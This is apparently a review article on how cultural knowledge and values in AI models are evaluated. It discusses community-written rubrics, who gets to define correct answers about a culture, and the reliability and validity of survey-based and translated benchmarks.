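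A discussion gives much more detail than a score, but people can't discuss every image a model produces. As a compromise, Johnson and colleagues used workshops to write a rubric that a model could then apply. Eight people from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed the Mridangam drum and the board game Pallanguzhi. Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker.

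Participants looked at real and AI-generated pictures, said whether each could be shown to the public, and explained why. Blind and low-vision participants heard a written description of each picture and brought a partner, nearly always sighted, who could discuss it with them. Everyone then listed what a good picture of the object must show. The researchers separated the visible features from the reasons for them, dropped features that participants disagreed about or thought less important, and wrote the rest as yes-or-no criteria.

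| What participants said | What the rubric requires |
|---|---|
| Without white cloth and a gold border, it's "just a saree" | Off-white cloth with a woven gold border three to five inches wide |
| Some canes in the pictures looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use | No curved handle and no wooden walking stick |
| A picture of the racing boat should include the standing oarsman who directs the crew | One person standing, unless there are no oarsmen |
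| A notetaker should preferably have a braille keyboard | A braille or a QWERTY keyboard |
| Some accepted red tape on a guide cane and others didn't | Nothing |

The scoring does not fully reflect what participants wanted. An empty boat automatically passes six of the ten criteria, although participants agreed that the standing oarsman should be there. Blind participants preferred braille keyboards partly because they wanted more public money for accessible technology, but the rubric treats the two keyboards as equally good.

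An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion. When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority view for more than 80% of them. But those views had shaped the rubrics, so new pictures and new participants would be a better test. The participants disagreed about a third of the pictures.

### How well automated scoring followed the rubrics

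Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who had led the work on each rubric labelled the images by hand, and GPT-4o applied the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the hand labels on 78% to 88% of the images. But most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would also agree with the researcher most of the time, and the last column shows how often.

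| Object | Appropriate, by hand | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o beat this simple strategy only for the guide cane. It recognised 22% of the good Pallanguzhi boards and approved 17% of the racing boats, although none of the boats met the rubric.

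GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher varied by criterion. It was 98% on whether a cane was white, but only 39% on whether the braille dots formed valid cells. Many of the criteria it handled badly were especially important to participants. Some are also poorly suited to judging a picture. For example, one requires the drum's heads to be goat, cow or buffalo skin, which even a person can't reliably tell from a photograph.

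GPT-4o also wrote its own rubrics for comparison. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but its braille notetaker rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing such drafts to community members first and holding full workshops only where a draft is badly wrong. This would save time, but people who start from a draft may overlook what it omits, as reviewers of other machine suggestions tend to do.

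### Who speaks for the community?

An organisation that works with a community may not share its members' views. In Samiksha's pilot, one health organisation preferred reassuring replies, even if they were slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references, so they can't both have represented the community's view. Seven of the 14 organisations in the full project had already launched a chatbot and two more were building one, so organisations that see no use for chatbots probably had little influence.

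Hamna and colleagues reply that data workers wrote the questions because the organisations themselves said they could not substitute for users. That helps, but the data workers were a narrow group too. The 15 in the pilot were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and only one had no education beyond high school. So none of the questions about caring for elderly relatives came from elderly people.

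Johnson and colleagues avoid the problem of representation by treating participants as experts on their own experience rather than as delegates. But their rubrics include only what participants agreed on, so a preference the group doesn't share, such as one person's liking for red tape on her cane, currently has no influence on the score. They acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view, and suggest further discussion or more than one set of criteria.

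*DisaBench* (2026) also depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. It tests models for harm to disabled people, using 175 prompts and 12 categories of harm created with participants. Four annotators with experience of several kinds of disability judged the replies. They could recognise harms such as pity, which general tests tend to miss, but four people can't cover every disability or how attitudes to each one vary between cultures.

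### Who sets the agenda?

Bhat and colleagues chose health, law, finance and education because these are priority areas for AI in India. The organisations could suggest themes only within those areas. A farmers' group might have put crops first, and a religious charity might have chosen something that no government lists as a priority.

Within each domain, the team collected similar numbers of questions on each theme, whether or not people ask about them equally often. The sample questions also influenced what people wrote. In the pilot, a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The collected questions were often less urgent than those people ask in practice.

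The researchers plan to add more domains, and each existing one has a category for questions outside its themes. They also want to ask the organisations how common different questions are, and to add questions from real chatbot logs. In a first attempt at using such logs, data workers adapted 260 questions into each of the pilot's three languages, but many made little sense outside the original conversation, and the team didn't use them to test the models.

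*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that starts from people's own use of chatbots. Members of a community share whole conversations, state what they were trying to do and rate how satisfied they were. They therefore choose the topics and define success themselves. However, this makes results hard to compare between communities that bring different tasks.

### What it costs, and who owns the result

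Hamna and colleagues say having people judge tens of thousands of replies would take too much time and money. The pilot paid 20 rupees for each evaluation task. If one task covers one reply, one human rating of every reply from all 17 models would cost about 8 million rupees, or roughly 90,000 dollars. That is not much for a large AI company, but the work would also take about 20,000 hours at three minutes per reply, and the cost estimate excludes training, coordination and the organisations' unpaid time.

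The team proposes letting LLM judges do most of the ranking and having people check the most important or risky results. Because people and LLM judges ranked GPT-5 so differently, people would also need to check a random sample, not just the cases the LLM judge flagged. Another option is for people to rate fewer replies. In the full study, nine of the 14 models got only about 1,000 ratings each, which is enough for a fair overall average but leaves about 90 per language.

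Workshops are harder to scale, and Johnson and colleagues accept that their method isn't feasible for the thousands of communities that use a general-purpose model. They also describe their workshops as consultation, since participants gave their views once and had no ownership of the rubrics. They warn that such work can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little, and that participants may never see better images in return.

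Some projects also aim to share control over the data. *Beyond Bias*, a collaboration between Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, includes governance rules that participants help write. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that communities should be able to withdraw recordings of their speech and control how the recordings are later used. Communities could also decide, for reasons of privacy or cultural protocol, that a system should not recognise some speech at all. The correct output for that speech would be no transcript, which a benchmark that rewards accurate transcription would count as a failure.

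## Who has the authority to say what is true of a culture

A community that keeps a recording out of a dataset decides for itself what an AI system may learn about it. Governments, companies, scholars, emigrants and other residents also claim to know what is true of a culture, and they often disagree. No institution settles these disagreements, so the people who build a dataset choose whom to believe when they decide which answers to mark correct.

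### States, companies and scholars

The South Korean government was involved in KorNAT from start to finish. Its science ministry funded the work, and the common-knowledge questions were based on its compulsory school curriculum. The Telecommunications Technology Association, which reviews datasets for the government, then assessed the dataset. Lee and colleagues describe KorNAT as having government approval.

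State authority is easiest to defend for this kind of knowledge because a curriculum is public, most adults have studied some version of it, and voters can replace the politicians responsible for it. But a government also has an interest in how people remember the past. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet Union, which promoted Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio and gave him an annual holiday. Official approval is also weak evidence of accuracy. KorNAT passed its official review, yet one of its published education weights is about five times what the population figures imply.

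Companies were also involved in KorNAT. Lee and colleagues thank teams at NAVER, SK Telecom, LG, KT and Kakao for discussions about planning the benchmark. One author worked at NAVER, whose model HyperCLOVA X came first on common knowledge with 70.7%. A model trained on a large amount of Korean text should do well, and nothing suggests that NAVER influenced the answers, but the results would be more convincing if no company whose model was tested had helped to plan the benchmark.

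OpenAI has more direct authority over IndQA, since it and its partners chose the 261 experts whose judgments became the answer key. A company can pay for knowledge that a volunteer project can't afford, and it has a commercial reason to find its models' mistakes. But the people of India didn't elect OpenAI or its experts, and by writing the test, OpenAI also decides what counts as success for its own product.

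Scholars can claim years of study, and they usually know where the evidence is thin. But they are rarely accountable to the people they describe, and many have been outsiders. Many anthropologists also doubt that anyone can write down a culture's correct answers. Since the 1980s, some have argued that a description of a culture always depends partly on who wrote it.

### What anthropologists object to

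*Hire Your Anthropologist!*, by Mai AlKhamissi and three colleagues, applies this tradition to 20 benchmarks and finds four ideas of culture among them. Benchmarks such as CulturalBench treat culture as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that a model can recall. NormAd, which asks whether everyday behaviour is acceptable in 75 countries, treats it as preference, a set of shared attitudes. Moral Stories treats it as dynamics, something people do in particular situations. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions, treats it as bias. BLEnD appears under both knowledge and dynamics. Most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge or preference, while anthropologists tend to see culture as something that people keep changing and arguing about.

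AlKhamissi and colleagues also identify six faults. This table gives one dataset for each.

| Fault | Dataset | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed online sources | Social Chemistry 101 | Takes social norms from Reddit, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male |
| Countries treated as cultures | CDEval | Uses national groups, which hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences |
| A few annotators standing for everyone | BLEnD | Has five people answer each question for a whole place |
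| Morality reduced to survey answers | MoralBench | Scores ethics by consensus, using a theory built on Western, educated samples |
| Assumed agreement | NormAd | Takes the majority judgment as correct |
| Missing context | CultureAtlas | Presents customs as trivia, without the circumstances that give them meaning |

The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand and applied their criteria unevenly. One of the 21 rows in their summary table, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models. They criticise BBQ for leaving out social history but don't mark it for missing context in the table. They mark BLEnD and CulturalBench for skewed online sources, although the answers in both came from recruited participants, not from Reddit or Wikipedia. Still, other evidence supports their main objections, including the regional differences that INDICA found within India.

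AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of building a benchmark. They also want datasets to keep more than one ground truth where people disagree, with communities saying which disagreements matter. They have not shown that a benchmark built this way would rank models differently.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object in particular to facts that programs collect from the web. For example, a program might extract from thousands of posts the statement that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". A Midwesterner who orders a pop gives evidence of where she comes from, usually without thinking about it, but someone who posts that Midwesterners say "pop" is passing on a belief about them and may never have been there. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such programs can collect only stereotypes, and that they miss any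 habit nobody thinks worth mentioning.

Beliefs about a culture can also persist after the culture has changed. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that comes from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education.

Calling these datasets "only stereotypes" is a little too strong, because a common belief about a group can be accurate, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the datasets have uses. Their argument also applies beyond web data. CulturalBench asked its writers how their culture differs from the American mainstream, so it too collected people's beliefs about their neighbours. Surveys that ask respondents about their own lives mostly avoid this problem.

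Dataset builders already know about many of these weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues read the limitations reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. In 40% of the papers, the researchers said they had covered too few cultures, in 28% that they had missed variation within groups, and in 12% that their data would not change as the culture did.

### What an imperfect key can still show

A dataset builder can reply that every test has to fix its categories somewhere, and that a rough answer key still reveals large failures. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows everything about the culture will score about 90% and one that knows half of it will score about 45%. The key clearly separates those two models, but it can't reliably separate two that score 84% and 86%. Similarly, the 2023 model that almost ruled out the answer most Russians surveyed had chosen would still fail if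 the sample were better.

This reply works less well when the errors are systematic. If the 10% of questions a model gets wrong are those on which a minority differs from the majority, the model can score 90% and still be wrong about that minority every time.

Zhou and colleagues accept fixed categories when those categories serve a particular product. Software companies have long adapted their programs to local markets without claiming to understand whole cultures. A team building a health chatbot could likewise group people by how much medical knowledge they have, which may be more useful than grouping them by nationality.

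Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that fixing a category is legitimate when the system's scope is limited, its makers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can appeal or revise the category. Publishing every annotator's vote, as the ScopeBench team did, records dissent but gives nobody a right of appeal.

One of Mushkani's projects shows how a category can become fixed even when many people take part. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space good, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on those criteria, often without preferring either. The training method converted their judgments into a choice between the two images, so it lost whatever the neutral answers meant. Mushkani's evidence comes from three such projects and 11 expert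 interviews, and nobody has tested whether the proposed rules produce better systems.

### Facts that groups dispute

Guey and colleagues did not want to choose between Popov and Italy's Guglielmo Marconi as the inventor of radio. Their dataset covers 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants from at least two nations. Americans credit Alexander Graham Bell with the telephone, for example, while Italians point to Antonio Meucci. The researchers therefore classify replies by how they assign credit instead of checking them against one correct name. A reply can present one claimant as settled fact, name a main claimant but mention a rival or note that credit is disputed, or treat the question as open. Only 4.6% of 75,896 replies from 11 models presented one claimant as settled fact.

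That figure probably overstates the models' performance. If each dispute had one open question in each of the 12 languages, 252 of the 1,380 prompts were open. The other 1,128, about four-fifths, named two claimants, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", so the model could tell from the prompt that a rival existed.

Which claimants a model named also depended on the language of the question. Popov appeared in 85% of replies to Russian questions and in about half of replies to questions in other languages. China's Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared more often when the question was in Chinese, by 19 percentage points. Bell and Newton appeared almost every time in every language. The results on names are more reliable than those on how open a reply was, because the two language models that classified the replies agreed on 98.4% of decisions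 about names but on only 79.1% of ratings on the three-level openness scale.

If a benchmark rewards a model for mentioning a dispute, someone still has to decide what counts as a dispute. Guey and colleagues required at least one peer-reviewed source, which gives scholars that power. A government can also influence the answer key by promoting a weak claim until scholars start writing about it.

A dataset about borders can separate what is true now from what ought to be true, because governments that both claim a territory can still agree on who controls it. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduces BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories. It records which country controls each territory separately from which countries claim it, and includes questions in the language of every claimant. But the list of territories comes from an English Wikipedia article, and only countries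 can be claimants, so the data leaves out the claims of stateless peoples. The dataset also uses only each country's majority language, so people living in a disputed territory may not find the questions in their own language.

Scholars disagree about whether to connect Erlitou, an archaeological site in China, with the late Xia dynasty or the early Shang. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a model's flat statement that Erlitou belonged to the Xia as a failure because it hid this debate. Most of the team worked at Shanghai University, with a Chinese state grant, so state funding doesn't always lead researchers to present a contested national history as settled.

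One study found faults of various kinds in more than 65% of AI replies to 1,066 questions about cultural heritage. A language model made most of these judgments, and heritage professionals assessed only the replies that were difficult for it to judge, so the 65% figure depends heavily on that model.

### Residents and outsiders as judges

The main reason to prefer residents' judgment of a custom to an outsider's is that residents see it as people practise it now. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared residents' and outsiders' judgments in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They collected more than 65,000 annotations of real and AI-generated images of six objects, including cars, cooking pots and plates of food. In one task, three people, one each in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, looked at the same image and said which regions have objects and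 backgrounds like those shown.

People were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region, including those with few distinctive features. The results for generated images were mixed, but outsiders more often accepted stereotypes. For example, they thought rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure represented Africa, but annotators in Africa did not. One annotator in Europe reasoned that African houses "were not developed".

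Hall and colleagues recommend using both residents and outsiders, because an image that outsiders accept and residents reject may well be a stereotype. Outsiders can then help identify stereotypes without deciding which answers are correct. Only one person per region judged each image, so the study can't show how much residents agree with one another. It also defines "resident" so broadly that someone in Kenya would count as an insider for a photograph from Morocco. Some annotators rejected real photographs of cooking pots from their own region. Others searched Google for similar pictures, which could have led them back to the stereotypes.

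Participants in Qadri and colleagues' South Asian workshops also thought foreigners would miss what a piece of jewellery or clothing implies. They said some of this knowledge was too implicit to put in a rubric. But many of them learned of unfamiliar norms during the workshop, so residents can be unaware of much of their own country's culture.

Two residents can also see different faults in the same thing. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests AI-generated images against cultural expectations, found a few images in which annotators had noticed different problems. Because the annotators had written down their reasons, the dataset could keep both objections instead of an average of two scores.

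The residents who take part may also be unrepresentative of their country. For *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot cultural errors, 13 of the 14 annotators for Bangladesh were men, while nine of the ten for South Korea were women and eight were under 25. A difference between the two countries' answer keys could therefore come from the annotators' gender.

### Emigrants and minorities

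Rules about who counts as an insider can exclude people who know a place well. Tonga and colleagues required their evaluators to have lived in the country for ten years and to have two native parents who also lived there. That excludes a woman born in Cairo to Sudanese parents, even if she has never lived anywhere else, and a man whose parents retired abroad last year. The team wanted to make sure its evaluators were authentic, but the rule partly tests ancestry. All ten evaluators also had a university degree, although the rule asked only for secondary school.

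Unlike most residents, emigrants can compare their home country with another. They can also speak more freely about a repressive state, and without them BLEnD could hardly have covered North Korea. The argument against relying on them is that their memories become outdated and their views change.

*Jury Duty* (2026) describes a dataset of opinions about images from five Americans and five people from mainland China, all fluent in both cultures. They also rated how Chinese or American each item was, which someone who knew only one of the cultures couldn't have done well. The researchers expect that requiring fluency in both cultures narrowed the gap between the two groups' opinions, though they had no group that knew only one culture for comparison. If they are right, an answer key made by emigrants and other bicultural people will make countries look more alike than they are.

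Members of a minority are often the only people who know its customs, and they suffer most when an AI system gets those customs wrong. That is a good reason to let them decide which answers about them are correct, even if the rest of the country would outvote them. But a minority has its own majority and dissenters, and its best-known leaders may not speak for its young people or its women. If each group has a separate answer key, someone must still decide who speaks for the group, and fewer people are available to make that decision.

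### Asking people what belongs to their culture

Researchers can survey many people instead of choosing a spokesperson. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby et al., 2026) reports a Google survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. Respondents chose from 19 social identities the three that mattered most when they thought about their culture. Overall, 48% chose religion or tradition, 39% family, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. Datasets that define culture by country therefore rely on an attribute that nearly two-thirds of respondents did not choose.

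Answers varied widely by country. Education came first in Italy (60%) and local area in Japan (53%), while ethnicity or tribe reached 74% in Indonesia and 70% in Nigeria. Because "religion or tradition" was a single option, an atheist who enjoys traditional New Year food might have chosen it, so the 48% doesn't measure how many people care about religion. The researchers say this option ranked in the top three everywhere, but in South Korea family, ethnicity and local area all ranked above it.

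The paper describes the sample as nationally representative, but it is an online quota sample, and only 56 people answered in Cameroon. The overall percentages match unweighted counts, so 533 people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had slightly more influence on them than 514 in India. Japan's published age figures may describe only 15 people, although the country had 320 respondents. The paper puts 26.7% of them in the youngest age band, which matches 4 out of 15 but no whole number out of 320, and Japan's other age figures are also exact fifteenths.

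The survey also asked whether any aspects of the respondents' culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, and between 21% and 36% were unsure, depending on the country. Those who said yes often mentioned religion, including prayers and sacred rituals. Others named painful history, such as slavery in the United States and massacres in Indonesia.

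Some of these answers are not really requests for a ban. One Brazilian objected to commercial depictions of samba and Carnival that ignore their context, and one Indian objected to stereotypes of India. Both might be satisfied with better depictions. Granting other requests would affect people who want the opposite. For example, the descendants of enslaved people may want AI systems to describe slavery accurately and often.

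When van Liemt and colleagues propose a top tier of content that AI should never produce, they cite monuments as a sensitive subject in the UAE. One survey respondent there had named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments, but the survey was open to anyone living in the country, so this person may well have been Egyptian. Van Liemt and colleagues also suggest making models more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location. Under such a rule, a minority's objection could decide what everyone else in the country is allowed to see.

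### How architecture came to 45%

The same survey included an open-ended question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most to people in their culture. A second Google team, which overlapped with the first, used the answers from nine of the countries to build Cultural Importance Vectors. Each vector lists 11 shares, one for each category, such as cuisine, events or sports. *Cultural Authenticity* presents these vectors as a baseline from people themselves for judging models.

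Architecture and physical spaces was the largest category in every country, averaging 45% and ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. Social practices and customs averaged 14%, values and beliefs 7%, and religious rituals 3%. The sorting method had a large effect on these figures, but people also often named buildings. The published answers include the Berlin Wall, the Colosseum and the temple of Borobudur, and the word "artifacts" in the question may have encouraged such answers.

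Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers into categories from an earlier academic framework. Its instructions were to choose the one category that best described the whole answer. The paper's examples show several labels for some answers, but the published percentages fit one label per person. Japan's 55.63%, for example, is 178 of its 320 respondents, and the figures for the other eight countries also fit their numbers of respondents. Someone who named food, clothing and language would therefore have counted towards only one of them.

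The categories also hide religion. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and the birthplace of Krishna in Mathura, and a Japanese respondent wrote "shrines and temples", but both answers were classified as architecture. Religious rituals account for 10% of India's vector, although 57% of the Indian respondents named religion or tradition among their three most important identities. Those two questions measure different things, but classifying temples as architecture clearly affects how prominent religion appears.

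The team checked 258 labelled answers and found that 97% of the labels were accurate, but this check can't detect what the labels left out. For example, "architecture" is an accurate label for an answer about temples, festivals and visits to family graves, even though it omits the festivals and the visits.

The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe each country. This time the grading model listed every category a reply mentioned. If everyone in an invented country answered, "Our temples, our food, our festivals and our respect for our parents," giving each answer one label could produce a vector of 100% architecture. A model that wrote the same sentence would get 25% for each of four categories and look badly wrong. The paper's finding that models give a flat, encyclopedic picture of culture is therefore partly a result of grading people and models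 differently. The category list used for models also included "history", which was missing from the list used for people.

The same problem affects the claim that all three models share a cultural bias, which is based on a correlation of about 0.97 between their errors. The team calculates each error by subtracting the human share from the model's share. If all three models gave every category equal weight, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1, whatever their cultural knowledge. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries culturally further from the United States. This finding is more informative, but it is based on only nine countries.

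Gemini came closest to the human answers in six of the nine. Google's researchers ran the comparison and Google's models did the sorting, so an independent team should repeat it. That team could apply the same instructions to people's and models' answers, allow several labels for each answer, and ask people in each country whether a temple belongs under architecture or religion.

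## Testing whether a dataset measures culture

Even if everyone with a claim to speak for a culture agreed on the answer key, a model's score against it could mean very little. The model might answer differently if someone reworded the question. A national key might hide differences between religious or income groups that matter as much as differences between countries. And a model with good knowledge of Estonia might fail a question about the country because it reads Estonian badly.

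### Does the model give the same answer twice?

Researchers often place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces a country's survey answers to two numbers. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tests how steady a model's place on the map is by putting ten survey questions to 12 models. It uses data from 88 countries to draw the map.

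They asked each question in 30 ways, changing only the instruction before it. The tone was neutral, friendly or blunt, and the instruction told the model to answer as "an average person", "a typical individual" and so on. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choice of words. Their noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is

NSR = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

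Each spread is a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The top line measures how much one model's answers vary when nothing important has changed. The bottom line measures how much the models' average answers differ. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to detect. These are the results for three models on "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

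| Model | Spread across seeds | Spread across wordings | Spread between models | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-Mini | 0.88 | 0.41 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.26 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 3.16 |

For Mistral-7B, the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16, so a single answer from it is almost useless for comparing it with other models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers. Larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two. When asked in 30 wordings whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 25 answers that differed from its answer to the first wording.

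A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. All ten models that the researchers could place were still in the self-expression half of the map, where earlier studies had also put models. So the broad finding that models lean towards Western values holds up, but a claim that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Canada may be unreliable.

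The ratio depends on which models are compared, because it divides a model's noise by the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose a model's answers have a total noise of 1 point, and the spread is 0.5 points between the models' averages and 2.5 points between the countries' averages. The ratio is 2, so the question can't reliably separate this model from the others. Dividing the same noise by the spread between countries gives 0.4, so the question could still show which countries the model resembles.

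Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four of the ten per model. But different models would lose different questions, so their positions would no longer be comparable. Another remedy is to average each model's answers across wordings. Mistral-7B gave usable answers to 18 of the 30 wordings of the question about God, and the typical error of their average is 3.74 / √18, or about 0.9. That is well below the spread between models, though the average still depends on which wordings the researchers chose.

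A model's answers can be consistent and still be poor. Qwen2.5-3B never had a ratio above 1, yet its position was so far towards the secular end that it fell off the top of the published map. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore call their ratio a check of reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not validity (whether they measure culture). Refusals need separate treatment. Llama3.1-8B declined all 30 versions of the questions on abortion and homosexuality, and would have looked perfectly reliable if the researchers had counted that as zero variation.

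### How the method changes the result

A researcher also has to decide how to collect a model's answers and how to compare them with people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) varies both methods. Libovický asked four small models 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries.

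Some prompts asked for a number only, and others asked for reasons first. The models either gave their most likely reply or produced many replies by sampling, which picks words at random in proportion to their probability. One of the measures was the mean squared difference from a country's average answer, with every scale stretched to run from 0 to 1. A gap of three points on a scale from 1 to 10 therefore adds (3/9)², or 0.11. For Mistral and the United States, the results were:

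| | Most likely reply | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Depending on the prompt and whether sampling is used, Mistral is either about as close to Americans as people in some Western countries are, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. Asking for reasons halved Mistral's distance from Americans with sampling but doubled it without sampling. All four models were closer to the American answers with sampling, regardless of the prompt.

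Libovický recommends sampling at least 100 replies per question, while earlier studies typically used between one and ten. The models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Results from larger models may depend less on the choice of method, but a team can find out only by trying more than one.

A model can match a country's distribution of answers to every question without reproducing how those answers are related. Suppose half of a country's people want religion to play a bigger role in society and also think mothers of young children should stay at home, while the other half disagree with both. A model that answers yes to each question half the time, independently at random, matches both response distributions exactly. But its answer to one question is unrelated to its answer to the other, even though every person in the country answers both the same way.

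The self-correlation distance is meant to catch this. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated, across respondents for a country and across repeated runs for a model, then measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were. Countries differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, and models differed from people by about 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral set-up that did best in the table above had a distance of 1.62, mainly because its answers correlated too strongly. Each run was a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, which may have made it more consistent.

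### Is the country the right unit?

INDICA showed that customs can differ between regions of one country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the effect of country on values with that of 15 personal traits, including education, income, religion, age and occupation. They used answers that 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel gave to the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training.

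Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered the same questions 20 times each, and the researchers kept each model's most common answer to each question. For each model, they scored every respondent from 0 to 1 on how closely the model's answers matched that person's. They then tried to predict these scores from what they knew about each person, including their country. If country explained 100% of the variation, everyone in Sweden would have the same score for a given model, and if it explained 0%, knowing someone's country would not help predict their score.

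Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 traits together. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. More than half of the variation was therefore between people who live in the same country and share all the recorded traits, so separate answer keys for women, graduates or Muslims would not capture it either.

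Among the groups, Muslims matched the models least well, scoring 0.051 below Protestants. The gap between Swedes, who matched best, and Bulgarians, who matched worst, was 0.090. To check whether such national gaps exist only because some countries have more graduates or fewer religious people, the researchers reweighted every country to the same mix of traits. The gaps hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

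The share explained by country also depends on the questions. The survey includes 21 short descriptions of people, and respondents say how much each person is like them. On these more abstract questions about values, country explained a much smaller share for most of the models. National answer keys are therefore easier to justify for a dataset about climate policy or gay rights than for one about how much people value loyalty or adventure.

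These percentages describe how well people match particular models, which is not quite the same as how much people differ from one another. The match also depends on how a model uses the scale. If a country's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75 and one that always answered 10 would score 0.55, though neither would be using any information about the country. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average match, 0.745, and tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that this kind of effect doesn't explain their main results, but it could explain some of the differences between models. They also used only English prompts and, apart from Israel, only European countries, so country may matter more in a worldwide comparison.

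### Which questions need cultural knowledge?

Many developers test a model in different languages by translating MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects. A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law after it is translated into Bengali. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 2,850 of the questions, 50 per subject, and marked those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators judged each question, and a label counted if half or more of them applied it.

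They labelled 28% of the questions "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic". Of the cases that named a culture, 86.5% named a Western one, and about three-quarters of those concerned the United States. A high score on the Bengali version of the sensitive questions therefore mainly shows that a model can read Bengali and knows about the United States.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the culturally agnostic ones, then compared each ranking with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed place on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. They take this as a sign that cultural content distorts rankings. But the agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to be similar to the full one. The sensitive set is also smaller, so chance affects its ranking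 more.

The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set and 10% of the agnostic one, while science and mathematics questions make up 3% and 45%. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, probably because humanities questions are easier for them. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, the agnostic questions were easier. Comparing cultural questions with general ones therefore requires matching them by subject first.

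### Can a translated test replace a local one?

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared translated MMLU with tests that people wrote directly in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests and measured how similarly the two tests in each pair ranked the models.

Similar rankings are weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing, because a strong model does well on almost everything. The researchers therefore predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding its score on the translated MMLU improved the prediction. They called an improvement robust if it was unlikely to be due to chance and remained when they removed any one family of models.

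| Local test | Ranking agreement (Kendall's tau) | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
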